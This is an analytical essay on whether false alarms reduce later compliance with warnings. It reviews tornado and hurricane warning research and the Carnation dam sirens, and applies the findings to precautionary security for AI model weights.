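# Cry-wolf effects after precautionary false alarms, from weather warnings to AI model security

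## What is a cry-wolf effect, and how could it apply to AI security?

A cry-wolf effect occurs when earlier false alarms make people less responsive to later warnings. The name comes from Aesop's fable of a shepherd boy who shouts "Wolf!" for fun until the villagers stop coming, and who then loses his sheep to a real wolf. Disaster researchers and forecasters have long debated whether too many tornado or hurricane warnings teach the public to ignore them. The same concern now applies to artificial intelligence (AI) because developers sometimes protect a new model as though it were dangerous before anyone knows whether it is.

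Suppose an AI company finishes training a model, and its staff cannot rule out that it would help someone build a biological weapon. The company cuts the number of employees with access to the model, moves it onto isolated machines and accepts several months of slower research. Further tests then show that the model would have given an attacker almost no help. A year later, the security team asks for the same restrictions on a more capable model. The executives remember the lost months and refuse, but this model is dangerous, and someone steals it.

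The first half of that story has a real counterpart. In May 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections than it had used for any earlier model. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company had prepared them when its latest model did not require them. When it switched them on, Anthropic had still not determined whether Claude Opus 4 required them. Its policy calls for stronger safeguards when a model reaches a set level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold, and also when the company cannot yet show that the model is far enough below it. Such a rule will sometimes put stronger safeguards on a model that does not need them. The second half of the story, the refusal, needs evidence.

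### What the locks protect

A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training sets and that encode the model's abilities. Producing them costs far more than using them. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American policy research organisation RAND, cites a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and an estimated cost of half a cent or less for such a model to process a thousand tokens (word fragments). A thief who copies the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model.

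A stolen copy of a model's weights cannot be recovered. While a model runs on its developer's machines, the developer can watch for abuse and cut people off, as Anthropic did with accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. The developer loses that control once the weights are on someone else's hardware. A thief could also remove the safeguards and pass on an unrestricted version, a risk that *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists among the reasons for protecting weights in hardware. Few such losses are publicly known. RAND counts one irreversible leak of a leading model, arguably two, and cites press reports on models from Meta and the French company Mistral. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented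 theft of weights as of December 2025, so advocates of strict security could not then cite a confirmed theft that better protection would have prevented.

RAND sorts security into five levels by the attackers a system could probably stop. Level 1 stops amateurs, level 2 stops most opportunistic professional hackers, and level 3 stops cybercrime syndicates and disloyal insiders. Level 4 stops standard operations by leading state agencies, and level 5 stops the few operations that the most capable states prioritize most. Level 4 requires much larger sacrifices of productivity and convenience than the levels below it, and RAND judged level 5 unattainable in 2024.

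Much of this work also takes years. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on the slow parts, such as secure buildings and specialised chips, because a company cannot add them at short notice. The task force behind it wants AI developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to activate level 5 security within six months of deciding to. A company that follows this advice starts spending on protection long before it has a model to test. Some of the money will probably go on dangers that never arrive or arrive later than expected.

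### Four links

The story of the refused request bundles together four claims:

1. A developer takes a precaution.
2. An audience notices the precaution and later judges that it was needless.
3. The audience's trust in the developer, or in the security team, falls.
4. Because trust has fallen, the audience gives less support to a later precaution that really is necessary.

Any of these can fail while the others hold, and evidence for one is not evidence for the rest. If each of the last three held half the time when the one before it did, a precaution would lead to the bad outcome one time in eight.

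The second link is not always automatic. The US National Weather Service broadcasts tornado warnings widely, but Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) point out in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* that it has no mechanism for telling the public afterwards that a warning was false, or why. People judge for themselves from what they saw of the storm, and they define "false alarm" differently.

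The third link seems to depend heavily on explanation. In the briefing note *False Alarms and Near Misses*, Brenda Mackie writes that people who understand why a false alarm happened are usually no less responsive to the next warning. She also notes that people who acted on a false alarm can feel foolish for having believed it, which is different from concluding that the forecaster is incompetent.

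The fourth link is the easiest to misread. The executives in the story might refuse another lockdown because the last one delayed their work by several months and they can't accept another delay, even if they think as highly of the security team as ever. That would be an ordinary dispute about whether the precaution is worth the delay, and they might have refused even if everyone had agreed that the last lockdown was necessary. To show a cry-wolf effect, one has to show that they refused because the earlier alarm was false.

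### Hits, misses and false alarms

Forecasters score their forecasts with a two-by-two table. The one below follows the layout used by NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, with precautions added to the rows.

| | The feared event happens | It does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| **Warning or precaution** | Hit (*a*) | False alarm (*b*) |
| **No warning or precaution** | Miss (*c*) | Correct silence (*d*) |

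Two measures come from it:

- False alarm ratio = *b* / (*a* + *b*), the share of all warnings that prove false.
- Probability of detection = *a* / (*a* + *c*), the share of all harmful events that a warning preceded.

The National Weather Service's *Glossary Forecast Verification Metrics* distinguishes the false alarm ratio from the false alarm *rate*, which is *b* / (*b* + *d*), the share of uneventful occasions on which someone raised an alarm. Specialists mix the two up. Barnes, Gruntfest and colleagues called the ratio the "false alarm rate" in *False alarms and close calls* (2007), and later published a correction titled *False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?* (2009).

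A low false alarm ratio does not prove that a forecaster is skilled. EUMeTrain's *False Alarm Ratio (FAR), Post AGreement (PAG) and False alarm rate (F)*, a training page for meteorologists, warns that a forecaster can lower the ratio by forecasting the event less often. This risks more misses, which the ratio does not count, so the page advises reading it together with the probability of detection.

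To apply the table to model security, one has to define "the feared event". It could be an attempted theft, or the discovery that the model would do great harm if stolen. A dangerous model that nobody tried to steal is a false alarm by the first definition and a hit by the second. The worry about overcaution mostly concerns the second, because security measures look excessive if the model turns out to be harmless, whether or not anyone tried to steal it.

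### Wrong three times in four

Suppose a forecaster assesses 1,000 situations. In 100 of them she puts the chance of harm at 25% and issues a warning. In the other 900 she puts it at 1% and stays silent. If she is well calibrated, harm occurs in about 25% of the first group and 1% of the second. Her record will then show roughly 25 hits, 75 false alarms, 9 misses and 891 correct silences.

Her false alarm ratio is 75/100, or 75%, but she made no error of judgement, because each of her estimates was as good as she claimed. Barnes and colleagues' figures give almost exactly the same ratio for US tornado warnings in 2003. Her probability of detection is 25/34, about 74%, and her false alarm rate is 75/966, about 8%. If she never warned, she would have no false alarms but would miss all 34 harmful events. Whether 25% is the right point at which to warn depends on the stakes. A precaution that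 reliably prevents the harm is worth taking at that probability if the harm would be more than four times as bad as the precaution. Mackie compares such precautions to fire insurance, which is not a mistake just because the house never burns down.

An audience should still learn something from a false alarm, because most audiences can't inspect the forecaster's reasoning, and a harmless outcome is some evidence that she exaggerates. Suppose an executive is 80% confident that the security team's warnings of a 25% danger are calibrated, and otherwise suspects that the true danger in such cases is 5%. A harmless outcome has a 75% chance on the first view and a 95% chance on the second. By Bayes' rule, one false alarm should lower the executive's confidence in the team from 80% to 76%, and three in a row should lower it to 66%. Averaged over both views, the executive's estimate of the danger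 behind the next warning falls from 21% before any false alarm to 18% after three.

These inputs are invented, and an executive who began with more suspicion, or who suspected something worse than a fivefold exaggeration, would lose more trust. But the evidence warrants a modest loss of trust, which would rarely turn a sensible precaution into a bad one. Lost trust would lead the executives to refuse the request, as in the story, only if they reacted much more strongly than this or if the arguments for and against the precaution were already nearly balanced.

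### The liar and the unlucky forecaster

In Aesop's fable *The Shepherd's Boy and the Wolf*, a boy tricks the villagers for fun and laughs when they come running. The moral is "You cannot believe a liar even when he tells the truth." *Revisiting the Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Trainor, Nagele and Scott, 2014) describes how academics and practitioners built on this logic when they asked whether weather warnings come too often, although forecasters are not trying to fool anyone.

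The difference matters because a source's credibility depends on how competent and how honest its audience thinks it is. The boy's shouts were no evidence of a wolf, and once the villagers had caught him laughing, they were right to ignore him. The forecaster's warnings are highly informative, since harm is 25 times as likely after she warns as when she doesn't. A run of false alarms might somewhat damage her reputation for competence, but it gives nobody a reason to think she is dishonest.

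Outsiders can't always tell which of the two they are dealing with. An AI developer that calls its own model dangerous is also advertising how powerful the model is, so an audience may suspect a sales pitch, as some people do of OpenAI's staged release of its language model GPT-2 in 2019. What the developer said at the time also matters. If it announced that the model *was* dangerous, a harmless outcome contradicts it. Anthropic said only that it did not yet know whether Claude Opus 4 was dangerous, which is consistent with either result (though people may well remember the lockdown without the caveat).

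### Who sees the precaution, and whose support counts

Tornado warnings are public, and the people who receive them are expected to act and can see within the hour whether a tornado came. Securing a model's weights requires nothing of outsiders, and most never learn about it. RAND observes that developers have much information about their security that they cannot effectively or responsibly share with outsiders, and its level 4 measures include treating the details of the weight security system as sensitive. People can't be disappointed by a precaution they don't know about, so for the public the second link usually breaks unless the developer announces the measure, as Anthropic did, or does something people notice, such as delaying a release.

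Inside the company, employees work under the security measures every day, and some of the experts RAND interviewed wanted the number of people with access to the weights cut to the low tens. Employees who think a rule is pointless can work around it, which is serious because insiders are one of the main threats. Executives decide whether to fund these measures. RAND's level 4 calls for putting leak prevention ahead of other company goals and for a security team with the power to resist pressure, and neither lasts long without executive support.

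Officials can make security measures mandatory. Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* reports that an Illinois law will require developers of the largest models to protect their weights from theft and tampering starting 1 January 2027. Governments may also have to help directly, since RAND expects the full set of level 5 measures to require assistance from the national security community. The public doesn't decide on particular security measures, but it hears the warnings that developers choose to make and can press officials to act on them or to leave the industry alone.

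One of these audiences can lose trust while the others keep it. An engineer who waited six months for permission to run experiments may be sick of the security team, while a legislator in Springfield has never heard of the episode.

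## Do people shelter less where tornado warnings are often false?

Tornado warnings are useful for testing whether a cry-wolf effect exists outside the laboratory. The National Weather Service issues more than two thousand a year, about three in four are false, and its archive records the place and time of each. Some counties get far more false warnings than others. If false alarms make people less likely to respond to warnings, residents of those counties should shelter less, and tornadoes there should kill and injure more of them.

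The research is split. Tornadoes hurt more people where the false alarm ratio is high, and a telephone survey found less sheltering in such places, but a larger survey of the southeastern United States found no such difference. All of this research is observational, since nobody can randomly assign counties to receive bad forecasts, so other differences between the counties could affect the results.

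### More casualties where warnings are usually false

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, studied US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. They used regression to hold other factors constant and found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with higher false alarm ratios. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher (roughly how far a typical area is from the average), expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher. The estimates vary with how the two economists drew the areas and how far back they counted warnings. Trainor and colleagues later gave the effect as 29% to 40%, but they cited an earlier paper by the pair.

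A second casualty study came about almost by accident. Cho and Kurdzo (2019), in *Weather Radar Network Benefit Model for Tornadoes*, wanted to put a dollar value on weather radars, and for that they had to know how casualties depend on warnings. They fitted this equation to tornadoes from 1998 to 2017:

ln(expected casualties) = 0.296 × ln(people in the path) + 6.29 × ln(energy density of the tornado) + 1.48 × (share living in mobile homes) + 0.579 × (local false alarm ratio) − 0.815 × (1 if there was a warning, 0 if not) + a constant

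Because the left side is a logarithm, the effects multiply. A false alarm ratio ten percentage points higher goes with 6% more casualties (e^0.0579 = 1.06), and a warning goes with about 55% fewer (e^−0.815 = 0.44). When Cho and Kurdzo used only tornadoes after 1 October 2007, the coefficient on the false alarm ratio was 0.622, which again means about 6% more casualties for ten points. None of those later tornadoes were in Simmons and Sutter's data, so the correlation appears in two separate sets of storms.

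Neither pair of researchers observed whether people took shelter. Cho and Kurdzo think the cry-wolf effect is the likely cause, but other things about a county could raise both its false alarm ratio and its casualties. The Weather Service counts a warning as false if nobody can confirm a tornado, and a thinly populated county has fewer people to see one. It may also have fewer sturdy buildings and longer drives to a hospital, which could raise casualties. Cho and Kurdzo note that the ratio also varies with the time of day, which their equation leaves out. Most people are asleep when a tornado strikes at 3 a.m., whether or not they trust warnings.

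Comparing warned and unwarned tornadoes could separate these explanations. If false alarms do harm by making people ignore warnings, the local false-alarm ratio should matter much less for tornadoes that strike without warning. If the ratio just marks out dangerous places, it should matter about equally for both. Cho and Kurdzo's equation can't be used to test this, because it has a single term for the ratio and applies it to every tornado. They also seem to have calculated one map of ratios for the years before October 2007 and another for the years after. If so, the ratio for a tornado in 2009 includes false alarms from as late as 2017, which can't have affected how people responded in 2009.

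Even if the whole correlation were causal, forecasters could issue many more false alarms before the harm cancelled the benefit of catching a few more tornadoes. If they warn of 70 out of 100 tornadoes with a false alarm ratio of 75%, they issue 280 warnings, 210 of them false. By Cho and Kurdzo's coefficients, catching five more tornadoes would cut casualties by about 5%. To cancel that gain, the false alarm ratio would have to rise by eight points, to 83%. That would take roughly 160 additional false alarms, or about 30 for each additional tornado caught.

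The real break-even point is probably lower. Forecasters already warn of at least 95% of the strong tornadoes that cause most deaths, compared with 67% of the weakest, so most of the additional tornadoes they detected would be weak. The calculation also ignores the time people lose while sheltering. Simmons and Sutter were less optimistic. They estimated that the Weather Service could not reduce casualties either by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes or by detecting fewer tornadoes to avoid false alarms.

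### Two surveys of what people did

Trainor and colleagues completed 804 telephone interviews with households after 17 weather events between 2008 and 2010, calling within about a month of each event. They asked what people had done when the warning came and compared the answers with each county's false alarm ratio over three years.

People in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to have acted. The coefficient for taking any protective action was −0.020 in log odds per percentage point. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.) A ten-point rise therefore multiplies the odds of acting by e^−0.20 = 0.82, which would bring a person with a 50% chance of acting down to 45%. For sheltering rather than doing nothing, the coefficient was −0.049, so a ten-point rise multiplies the odds by 0.61. If 100 people had sheltered for every 100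 who did nothing, only 61 would now shelter for every 100 who did nothing. The odds of seeking information or protecting property rather than doing nothing fell by 24%.

Other factors mattered at least as much. Households without a family emergency plan had less than half the odds of acting compared with those that had one. The false alarm ratio would have to rise by 38 points to lower the odds as much.

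Trainor and colleagues called this the first quantitative evidence of a direct link between the false-alarm ratio and protective behaviour, and urged "significant caution" in interpreting it. Only 11% of the sampled numbers yielded an interview. The interviewers called landlines, and their sample overrepresented women (66%) and people over 65 (31%).

The small number of events is a worse problem than the response rate. Everyone interviewed after the same event has the same county false-alarm ratio, so the 804 interviews contain only about 17 different ratios. Trainor and colleagues describe no correction for this, and without one the result looks more certain than it is. The storms also differed a great deal. The sample includes 91 people in Riley County, Kansas, after a violent tornado, and 51 in Denver after a false alarm. The regression had no term for the severity of the storm, so if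 the counties with high ratios happened to get milder storms, their residents had less reason to shelter. Each ratio covered three years, including the year of the event, so Denver's false alarm helped raise the ratio used to explain how Denver responded.

For *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) ran four online surveys in the summer of 2016 with 4,162 residents of twelve southeastern states, about a quarter of whom lived in mobile homes. They matched each person's postcode to the county's false alarm ratio over the previous five years and asked whether the person had acted on a tornado warning. Neither that ratio nor the number of warnings the county had received predicted whether people said they had acted.

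The table puts these results on the same scale. The 95% intervals follow from the published standard errors.

| Study | What it measured | Change when the local ratio is ten points higher | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and Kurdzo, 1998–2017 | Casualties per tornado | +6% | +3% to +9% |
| Cho and Kurdzo, after October 2007 | Casualties per tornado | +6% | +2% to +11% |
| Trainor and colleagues | Odds of any protective action | −18% | −29% to −6% |
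| Trainor and colleagues | Odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing | −39% | −52% to −22% |
| Lim and colleagues, surveys 1 and 2 | Odds of protective action | +6% | −3% to +15% |
| Lim and colleagues, surveys 3 and 4 | Odds of protective action | +3% | −6% to +13% |

The intervals for protective action in the two survey projects barely overlap. Lim and colleagues' intervals exclude an 18% drop, so a lack of data alone doesn't explain why they saw no effect. A difference in the projects' designs probably explains the conflicting results.

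Geography is one possible explanation for the studies' different results. Trainor and colleagues compared counties from Oklahoma to the Bronx, while Lim and colleagues controlled for state and so made comparisons mostly within states. If the link between false alarms and inaction reflects regional differences in housing, storms or habits, controlling for state would remove much of it.

Lim and colleagues' design has weaknesses that could hide a real effect, though. They relied on people's memory of a past tornado, and they recruited an online panel to fill demographic quotas instead of drawing a random sample. Their counties had averaged fewer than 13 warnings in five years, so each county's false-alarm ratio is a rough measure, which pulls the estimated effect towards zero. About 30% of the respondents lived in counties where every warning had been false, which leaves little variation among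 the highest ratios.

Self-reports and casualty counts can also disagree because they cover different people. Surveys mostly describe people who were warned but not hit, while casualties come from the few in the tornado's path, and those who died can't be surveyed. Slower reactions might also raise casualties without changing survey results, since someone who sheltered three minutes late would still answer yes to "did you take action?"

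### Hardly anyone knows the ratio

Surveys don't support the simplest account of the cry-wolf effect, in which people notice the false alarms. Trainor and colleagues asked people to rate how common false alarms were in their area, from 1 for never to 10 for all the time. Almost two thirds answered 1 or 2, although in most of the areas more than half of warnings were false. Lim and colleagues' respondents guessed, on average, that 39% of warnings were false, when the true average for their counties was 87% to 88%. Their guesses also had almost no correlation with the actual ratio where they lived (0.013 and 0.009, where 1 would be a perfect correlation).

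Part of this gap may arise because both teams asked how *frequent* false alarms were, not what share of warnings were false. At Lim and colleagues' averages, a county would have had about 11 false alarms in five years. Someone who hears two a year could reasonably call false alarms rare, even if they have never heard a correct warning. Trainor and colleagues also called people soon after storms that had mostly produced real tornadoes, when warnings had just proved correct.

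Still, it is strange that the ratio should predict what people do if they don't know it. In Trainor and colleagues' data, a higher actual ratio predicted less action, but people's ratings of how common false alarms were did not.

One explanation is that false alarms change people's habits without first changing their conscious opinion of warnings. Someone who has gone down to the basement for ten false alarms may be slower to go the eleventh time, even if they have never estimated how often warnings are false. People can also become slower to respond because those around them are slow. When Lim and colleagues asked why people had not acted, 443 respondents chose the answer that no one else was taking action.

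The survey question may have measured perception badly. Trainor and colleagues reduced a ten-point scale to three levels, with most people in the lowest, and such a crude measure could easily miss a real connection. Confounding is another possible explanation. If the county ratio reflects milder storms or regional differences, it will predict behaviour whether or not anyone has noticed the false alarms.

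Lim and colleagues found that people who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have taken protective action, with about 8% higher odds for a ten-point difference in perceived false alarms. But people who thought tornado alerts were more accurate were also more likely to have acted, with 17% to 19% higher odds for a ten-point difference. Lim and colleagues call the result counterintuitive and leave the explanation to later research.

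The causation could run backwards, with sheltering making people more aware of false alarms. Someone who sheltered for half an hour and came out to find nothing has good reason to remember the false alarm, while someone who ignored the warning may never have learned whether it was false. Or people who follow the weather closely might notice more false alarms and act on more warnings. The result is therefore poor evidence that false alarms make people more careful. It also conflicts with a survey of Nebraska undergraduates, described by Lim and colleagues, in which students who thought false alarms were more common were less likely to seek shelter.

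### Trust, misses and blame

In a large regional survey, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015, *False Alarms and Missed Events*) found that people who thought their warning system was less accurate trusted the National Weather Service less, and that people who trusted the Service less were less likely to say they would protect themselves in a hypothetical warning. When they compared the answers with the Service's archives, they found that people's sense of accuracy partly reflected actual errors near them, along with their knowledge and background. These results fit the cry-wolf account better than the near-zero correlations that Lim and colleagues found.

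The survey's weak point is that it measured trust, perceived accuracy and intended response in the same interview. As Trainor and colleagues point out, people who already distrust the Weather Service may remember its mistakes more readily, so low trust could cause them to perceive more errors. People who say they would shelter also may not do so when a real warning comes at night.

In Trainor and colleagues' data, people in counties with higher false alarm ratios did trust their local weather providers slightly less (a correlation of −0.12). But their lower rate of protective action remained after the regression controlled for trust, so lost trust, at least as measured on the study's five-point scale, can't be the whole explanation.

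Ripberger and colleagues found that both false alarms and missed tornadoes reduce trust. Forecasters who held back warnings to protect their credibility would therefore lose some trust through the additional misses. Similarly, an AI developer that relaxed the security around its model weights to avoid looking alarmist would avoid some complaints about needless lockdowns, but a theft would damage its reputation far more visibly.

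People also disagree about what a false alarm is and whether anyone is to blame for it. When Trainor and colleagues asked respondents to define the term, 41.1% described a justified warning that didn't come true, such as one for a funnel cloud that never touched down. Another 35.2% described a warning issued without good reason. Some of this second group meant honest mistakes, such as a spotter misreading a cloud, but others spoke of being lied to. Siren tests and malfunctions accounted for 6.8% of answers, and 2.3% of respondents said there was no such thing as a false alarm with tornadoes.

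A sizeable minority of the public, then, defines a false alarm as an unjustified warning. Trainor and colleagues found that these people were no less likely to protect themselves than people who defined false alarms as justified. But the question was about definitions, and someone can define a false alarm as a baseless warning while believing that their own forecasters hardly ever issue one. A better test would be to ask people whether they blame anyone for a particular warning, and then observe how they respond to the next.

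People generally react mildly to false alarms. Lim and colleagues asked how people feel during a tornado warning and after it proves false. On a five-point scale, relief rose by 1.63 points, gratitude by 1.38 and embarrassment by only 0.12. Anger and contempt did not change measurably.

When asked about the future, 57.9% of respondents said false alarms made them more likely to listen to warnings and follow directions, while 44.3% said false alarms made them more critical of warnings. Some must have agreed with both, since the figures total more than 100%. A person can take warnings seriously and still want to check them, and 55% said they would look for more information before deciding whether to act. If a tornado is only minutes away, checking can use up the time people have to reach shelter.

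### Smaller and shorter warnings

Comparing counties will probably never show whether false alarms make people shelter less, because counties differ in too many other ways. Following the same places through a change in forecasting practice would be a better test, and the Weather Service has made several such changes.

In October 2007 the US National Weather Service stopped warning whole counties and began warning only the threatened area, outlined on a map. In Cho and Kurdzo's data, the average warning area shrank from 2,370 to 967 square kilometres, while the false alarm ratio fell only from 76.3% to 72.2%. If people respond to the ratio, Cho and Kurdzo's coefficient implies that this drop should have reduced casualties by about 2%, which is too little to detect when a single bad year can dominate the data.

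The Weather Service also issued fewer warnings each year after the switch. Multiplying the yearly number of warnings by their average area shows that a typical place came under a false warning only about a quarter as often as before, though residents would have noticed less of a drop wherever sirens still sounded across the whole county. The coefficient after the switch, 0.622, was about the same as for the whole period. An effect that depends on personal experience might have weakened, since it is hard to learn that warnings are unreliable from one warning every few years. The similar coefficients are therefore evidence that the correlation comes from lasting differences between places, but only weak evidence, because the estimates are rough.

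The tornadoes of 2011 pushed forecasters further towards issuing fewer warnings. Almost 80% of warnings in Birmingham, Alabama, were false, and the meteorologist James Spann says in The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* that "a high false alarm ratio in 2011 killed people" there. According to the same article, the Weather Service reached a similar conclusion about Joplin, Missouri. Bentley (2021) describes a move to shorter warnings, with an apparent emphasis on reducing false alarms. Bentley also describes the nationwide adoption in March 2016 of warnings that state the expected impact and whether anyone has observed the tornado.

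Lim and colleagues note that since 2012 the false alarm ratio has fallen, but so have the probability of detection and the time between a warning and the tornado. This makes before-and-after comparisons difficult. A fall in casualties might be due to fewer false alarms, but casualties could also rise because more tornadoes were missed or warnings gave less notice, even if people had become more willing to shelter.

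More recently, Ugarov (2023), in *Lives Saved versus Time Lost*, surveyed households about how they would respond to warnings that stated a probability. In his postal survey, 60% said they would take some protective action, which could include just looking for more information, if the chance of a tornado within ten miles was 20%. In his internet survey, 59% said they would do so at a 10% chance. He estimates that the comparable probability for an ordinary tornado warning is about 35%. If people would do as they say, most would respond to warnings that are false more often than current ones, provided they knew the odds in advance. These are again stated intentions, and Ugarov did not test whether a run of false alarms would change them.

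The evidence that false alarms make people shelter less from tornadoes is suggestive but weak. The casualty studies have large samples and agree with each other, but they don't measure behaviour directly. The two surveys of behaviour contradict each other, and the one that found an effect is based on only 17 events. A reasonable reading is that a ten-point increase in the false alarm ratio might raise casualties by up to about 6%, though some or all of that increase could be due to other differences between places. An effect of that size would be worth forecasters' attention, but it would be much smaller than if people stopped responding to warnings altogether.

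## Do people ignore rare, costly warnings after one proves needless?

Hurricane evacuation orders are more like AI security measures than tornado warnings are. Some counties get two or three tornado warnings a year, and each means perhaps half an hour in the basement. An evacuation may come once in several years, and a family can lose several days' wages, pay for a hotel and spend a day in traffic. A governor or mayor takes responsibility for the order, and if the storm misses, people argue about whether it was right. An AI company's executives face much the same argument when they slow research for months to protect a model that turns out to be harmless.

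Evacuations are an imperfect comparison for AI model security because evacuees can see the next morning whether their street flooded, while a company may never learn whether a thief would have taken an unprotected model. Evacuations are also rare, so the evidence on them comes from a few storms and towns, whereas the tornado studies could draw on thousands of warnings.

### Two hurricanes that missed South Carolina

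In the summer of 1996, Hurricanes Bertha and Fran both threatened South Carolina, and each time the governor ordered people to leave low-lying areas along the whole coast. Both storms came ashore in North Carolina instead. In *Crying Wolf*, Dow (1998) describes a survey she ran with Susan Cutter less than two weeks after Fran. Their team interviewed 128 residents of Hilton Head and 143 of Myrtle Beach at the entrances of large shops. Of those interviewed, 42% had left for Bertha and 60% for Fran, and 76% had made the same choice both times.

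The team also asked whether people would evacuate for another hurricane. About a third said yes, 48% said it depended and 21% said no. Only a few of those who said no gave the recent misses as their reason. Dow gives no percentage for this group, but only about 57 people across the two samples said no, so "a few" of them would be a very small share of everyone interviewed. The largest group of refusers thought their home was safe, or safer than anywhere else. Most refusers (81%) had stayed home for both storms, so they hadn't spent a day in traffic that summer obeying a needless order.

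Dow concludes that crying wolf played only a minor role. The rise from 42% to 60% only weakly supports this, because Fran was the stronger storm, and even more people might have left if Bertha had never happened. The reasons people gave are also doubtful evidence. Fewer than 2% of those who said "it depends" named an order from the governor or local officials as a factor. Yet *Who Leaves and Who Stays?*, a meta-analysis of 38 studies of responses to real hurricane warnings, found that official warnings consistently affect whether households leave. If people underestimate how much an order influences them, they may also underestimate the influence of an earlier false alarm.

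Dow also reports that government officials had lost a good deal of credibility. Only 6% to 8% of respondents ranked the governor's office as a reliable source, compared with 15% to 18% for the Weather Channel, a cable station. But the team had no survey from before Bertha to compare this with, and people may have preferred the Weather Channel simply because it told them more about the storm.

### The same people through six storms

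In *South Carolina's Response to Hurricane Floyd*, Dow and Cutter (2000) used a better method. They surveyed 123 residents of Horry County, which includes Myrtle Beach, whom they had first interviewed in 1998. The table lists the storms in order.

| Storm | Date | Highest wind speed (mph) | Share who left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bertha | July 1996 | 115 | 38% |
| Fran | August–September 1996 | 121 | 46% |
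| Bonnie | August 1998 | 115 | 44% |
| Dennis | August–September 1999 | 104 | 17% |
| Floyd | September 1999 | 155 | 84% |
| Irene | October 1999 | 109 | 7% |

After the first four storms were near misses for the county, 84% of the group left for Floyd. The false alarms may have had some effect on these people, but most of them would still leave for a storm that looked terrible. Bertha and Bonnie had the same highest wind speed, and slightly more people left for Bonnie, although they had been through two needless evacuation orders by then.

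Dennis and Irene suggest the opposite. Irene's winds were a little stronger, but fewer than half as many people left than for Dennis. Floyd came between them, and some drivers evacuating for Floyd took more than 15 hours to cover 100 miles. People may have been tired of leaving for nothing, or they may not have wanted to sit in traffic again. The storms' tracks and the official advice may also have differed enough to explain the gap, so I would not put much weight on either pair.

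The group, whose members had agreed to a second survey, was also unusually willing to leave. When Dow and Cutter telephoned a random sample of coastal residents, only 62% of those from Horry County said they had left for Floyd. Four of the 15 people in the repeat group who explained why they had stayed gave past experience as their main reason, as did four of the 76 who explained why they had left.

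Residents judged the order separately from the way officials carried it out. The traffic jams led to furious press coverage and an apology from the governor, but 84% to 87% of the people in the two surveys said evacuating had been appropriate given the uncertainty about Floyd's track. By June 2000 the state had a plan to reverse the inbound lanes of the motorway with the worst jams. If employees resent a security measure, managers should likewise find out whether they think it was unnecessary or just badly run, because a company can fix how a measure is run without weakening its security.

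Phone records avoid the problem of faulty memory. UCLA Anderson Review describes a study that tracked where every smartphone in Florida spent the night around the time of Hurricane Irma in 2017. The researchers sorted the phones' owners into likely Trump and likely Clinton voters, so they compared political groups rather than people with different histories of false alarms.

The same method could test for a cry-wolf effect. In 2022 forecasters expected Hurricane Ian to hit the Tampa area, but it came ashore near Fort Myers. Researchers could compare Tampa residents whom officials had told to leave for Ian with neighbours just outside the evacuation zone, using the share of each group that left the next time both received an order.

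### Close calls and baseless alarms

The two-by-two table of hits and misses classifies Fran as a false alarm for South Carolina, along with a siren set off by a wiring fault. Barnes and colleagues wanted to separate these cases, and called events like Fran close calls, in which the hazard was real but struck elsewhere. Someone in Myrtle Beach who saw what Fran did to North Carolina had good reason to think that the forecasters were competent and the town had been lucky.

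People don't always ignore a warning after an earlier one proves needless. In *Close encounters*, Dillon reports that people who see a near miss as a disaster that almost happened are more likely to protect themselves next time, while those who see it as a disaster their town or house withstood are less likely to. Dillon thinks near misses change how bad people expect the consequences to be more than how likely they think the event is. A person could therefore trust the next forecast and still decide not to evacuate. People would then take fewer precautions even though warnings had lost no credibility, and a survey that measured only trust would not detect the change.

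An AI security team can also truthfully describe a false alarm as a close call if tests show that the model fell just short of being able to help a weapons maker. That description will probably make colleagues more willing to accept the next lockdown. But if the model was nowhere near dangerous, calling it a close call would be misleading, and people who found out would have reason to doubt the team's honesty.

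Iben Browning raised a baseless alarm in 1990 when he predicted that a major earthquake would strike near New Madrid, Missouri, around 3 December. Nearly all seismologists rejected the prediction, but heavy news coverage of it caused serious public alarm. No earthquake came. In *Changes in media credibility when a predicted disaster doesn't happen*, Major and Atwood studied how people then judged the credibility of what they had read and heard. Some lowered their opinion of it, while others raised it. These changes can cancel out in an average, so a survey may find no overall change in trust even if some people have stopped listening.

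The Southeast Missourian (1998) reported that later research by the sociologist John Farley found people in the region were no longer very worried about a major earthquake. That is only weak evidence of a cry-wolf effect, since nearly eight quiet years would calm most people anyway. Browning's failure also proved the seismologists right, so the episode is a better test of whether a bad prediction hurts the experts who disagreed with it than of whether experts lose credibility from their own false alarms.

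### The sirens in Carnation

The strongest evidence for a cry-wolf effect after disruptive alarms comes from Carnation, Washington, a town of about 2,000 people below a 200-foot dam owned by the City of Seattle. If the dam failed, a 30-foot wave could reach the town, and residents would have at most an hour to leave. On 28 July 2020, a crew working on the warning system accidentally set it off. Sirens sounded for about 40 minutes while a loudspeaker announced that the dam had failed. According to Nautilus, traffic out of town came to a standstill, and resident Collienne Becker went home to wait for the water because she could not get through.

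Seven more false alarms followed over the next four years. Becker told Nautilus that she would now wait and try to find out whether an alarm was real, although she knew that waiting was probably wrong. Another resident, Hozjan, told KIRO 7 that people in town stay home until they know whether an alarm is real. The mayor, Jim Ribail, told Nautilus that he drove to the evacuation site whenever the alarm sounded and that nobody joined him. He told KUOW that he expects people to stay put in a real emergency.

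This evidence comes from a few interviews, and nobody counted how many people left each time. The evacuation site may have been empty partly because people quickly learned that the later alarms were false. The senior centre's director, Kira Avery, said that the alarms had made her organisation better prepared. Still, without some loss of trust in the siren, it is hard to explain why the roads jammed in 2020 but the evacuation site was empty later.

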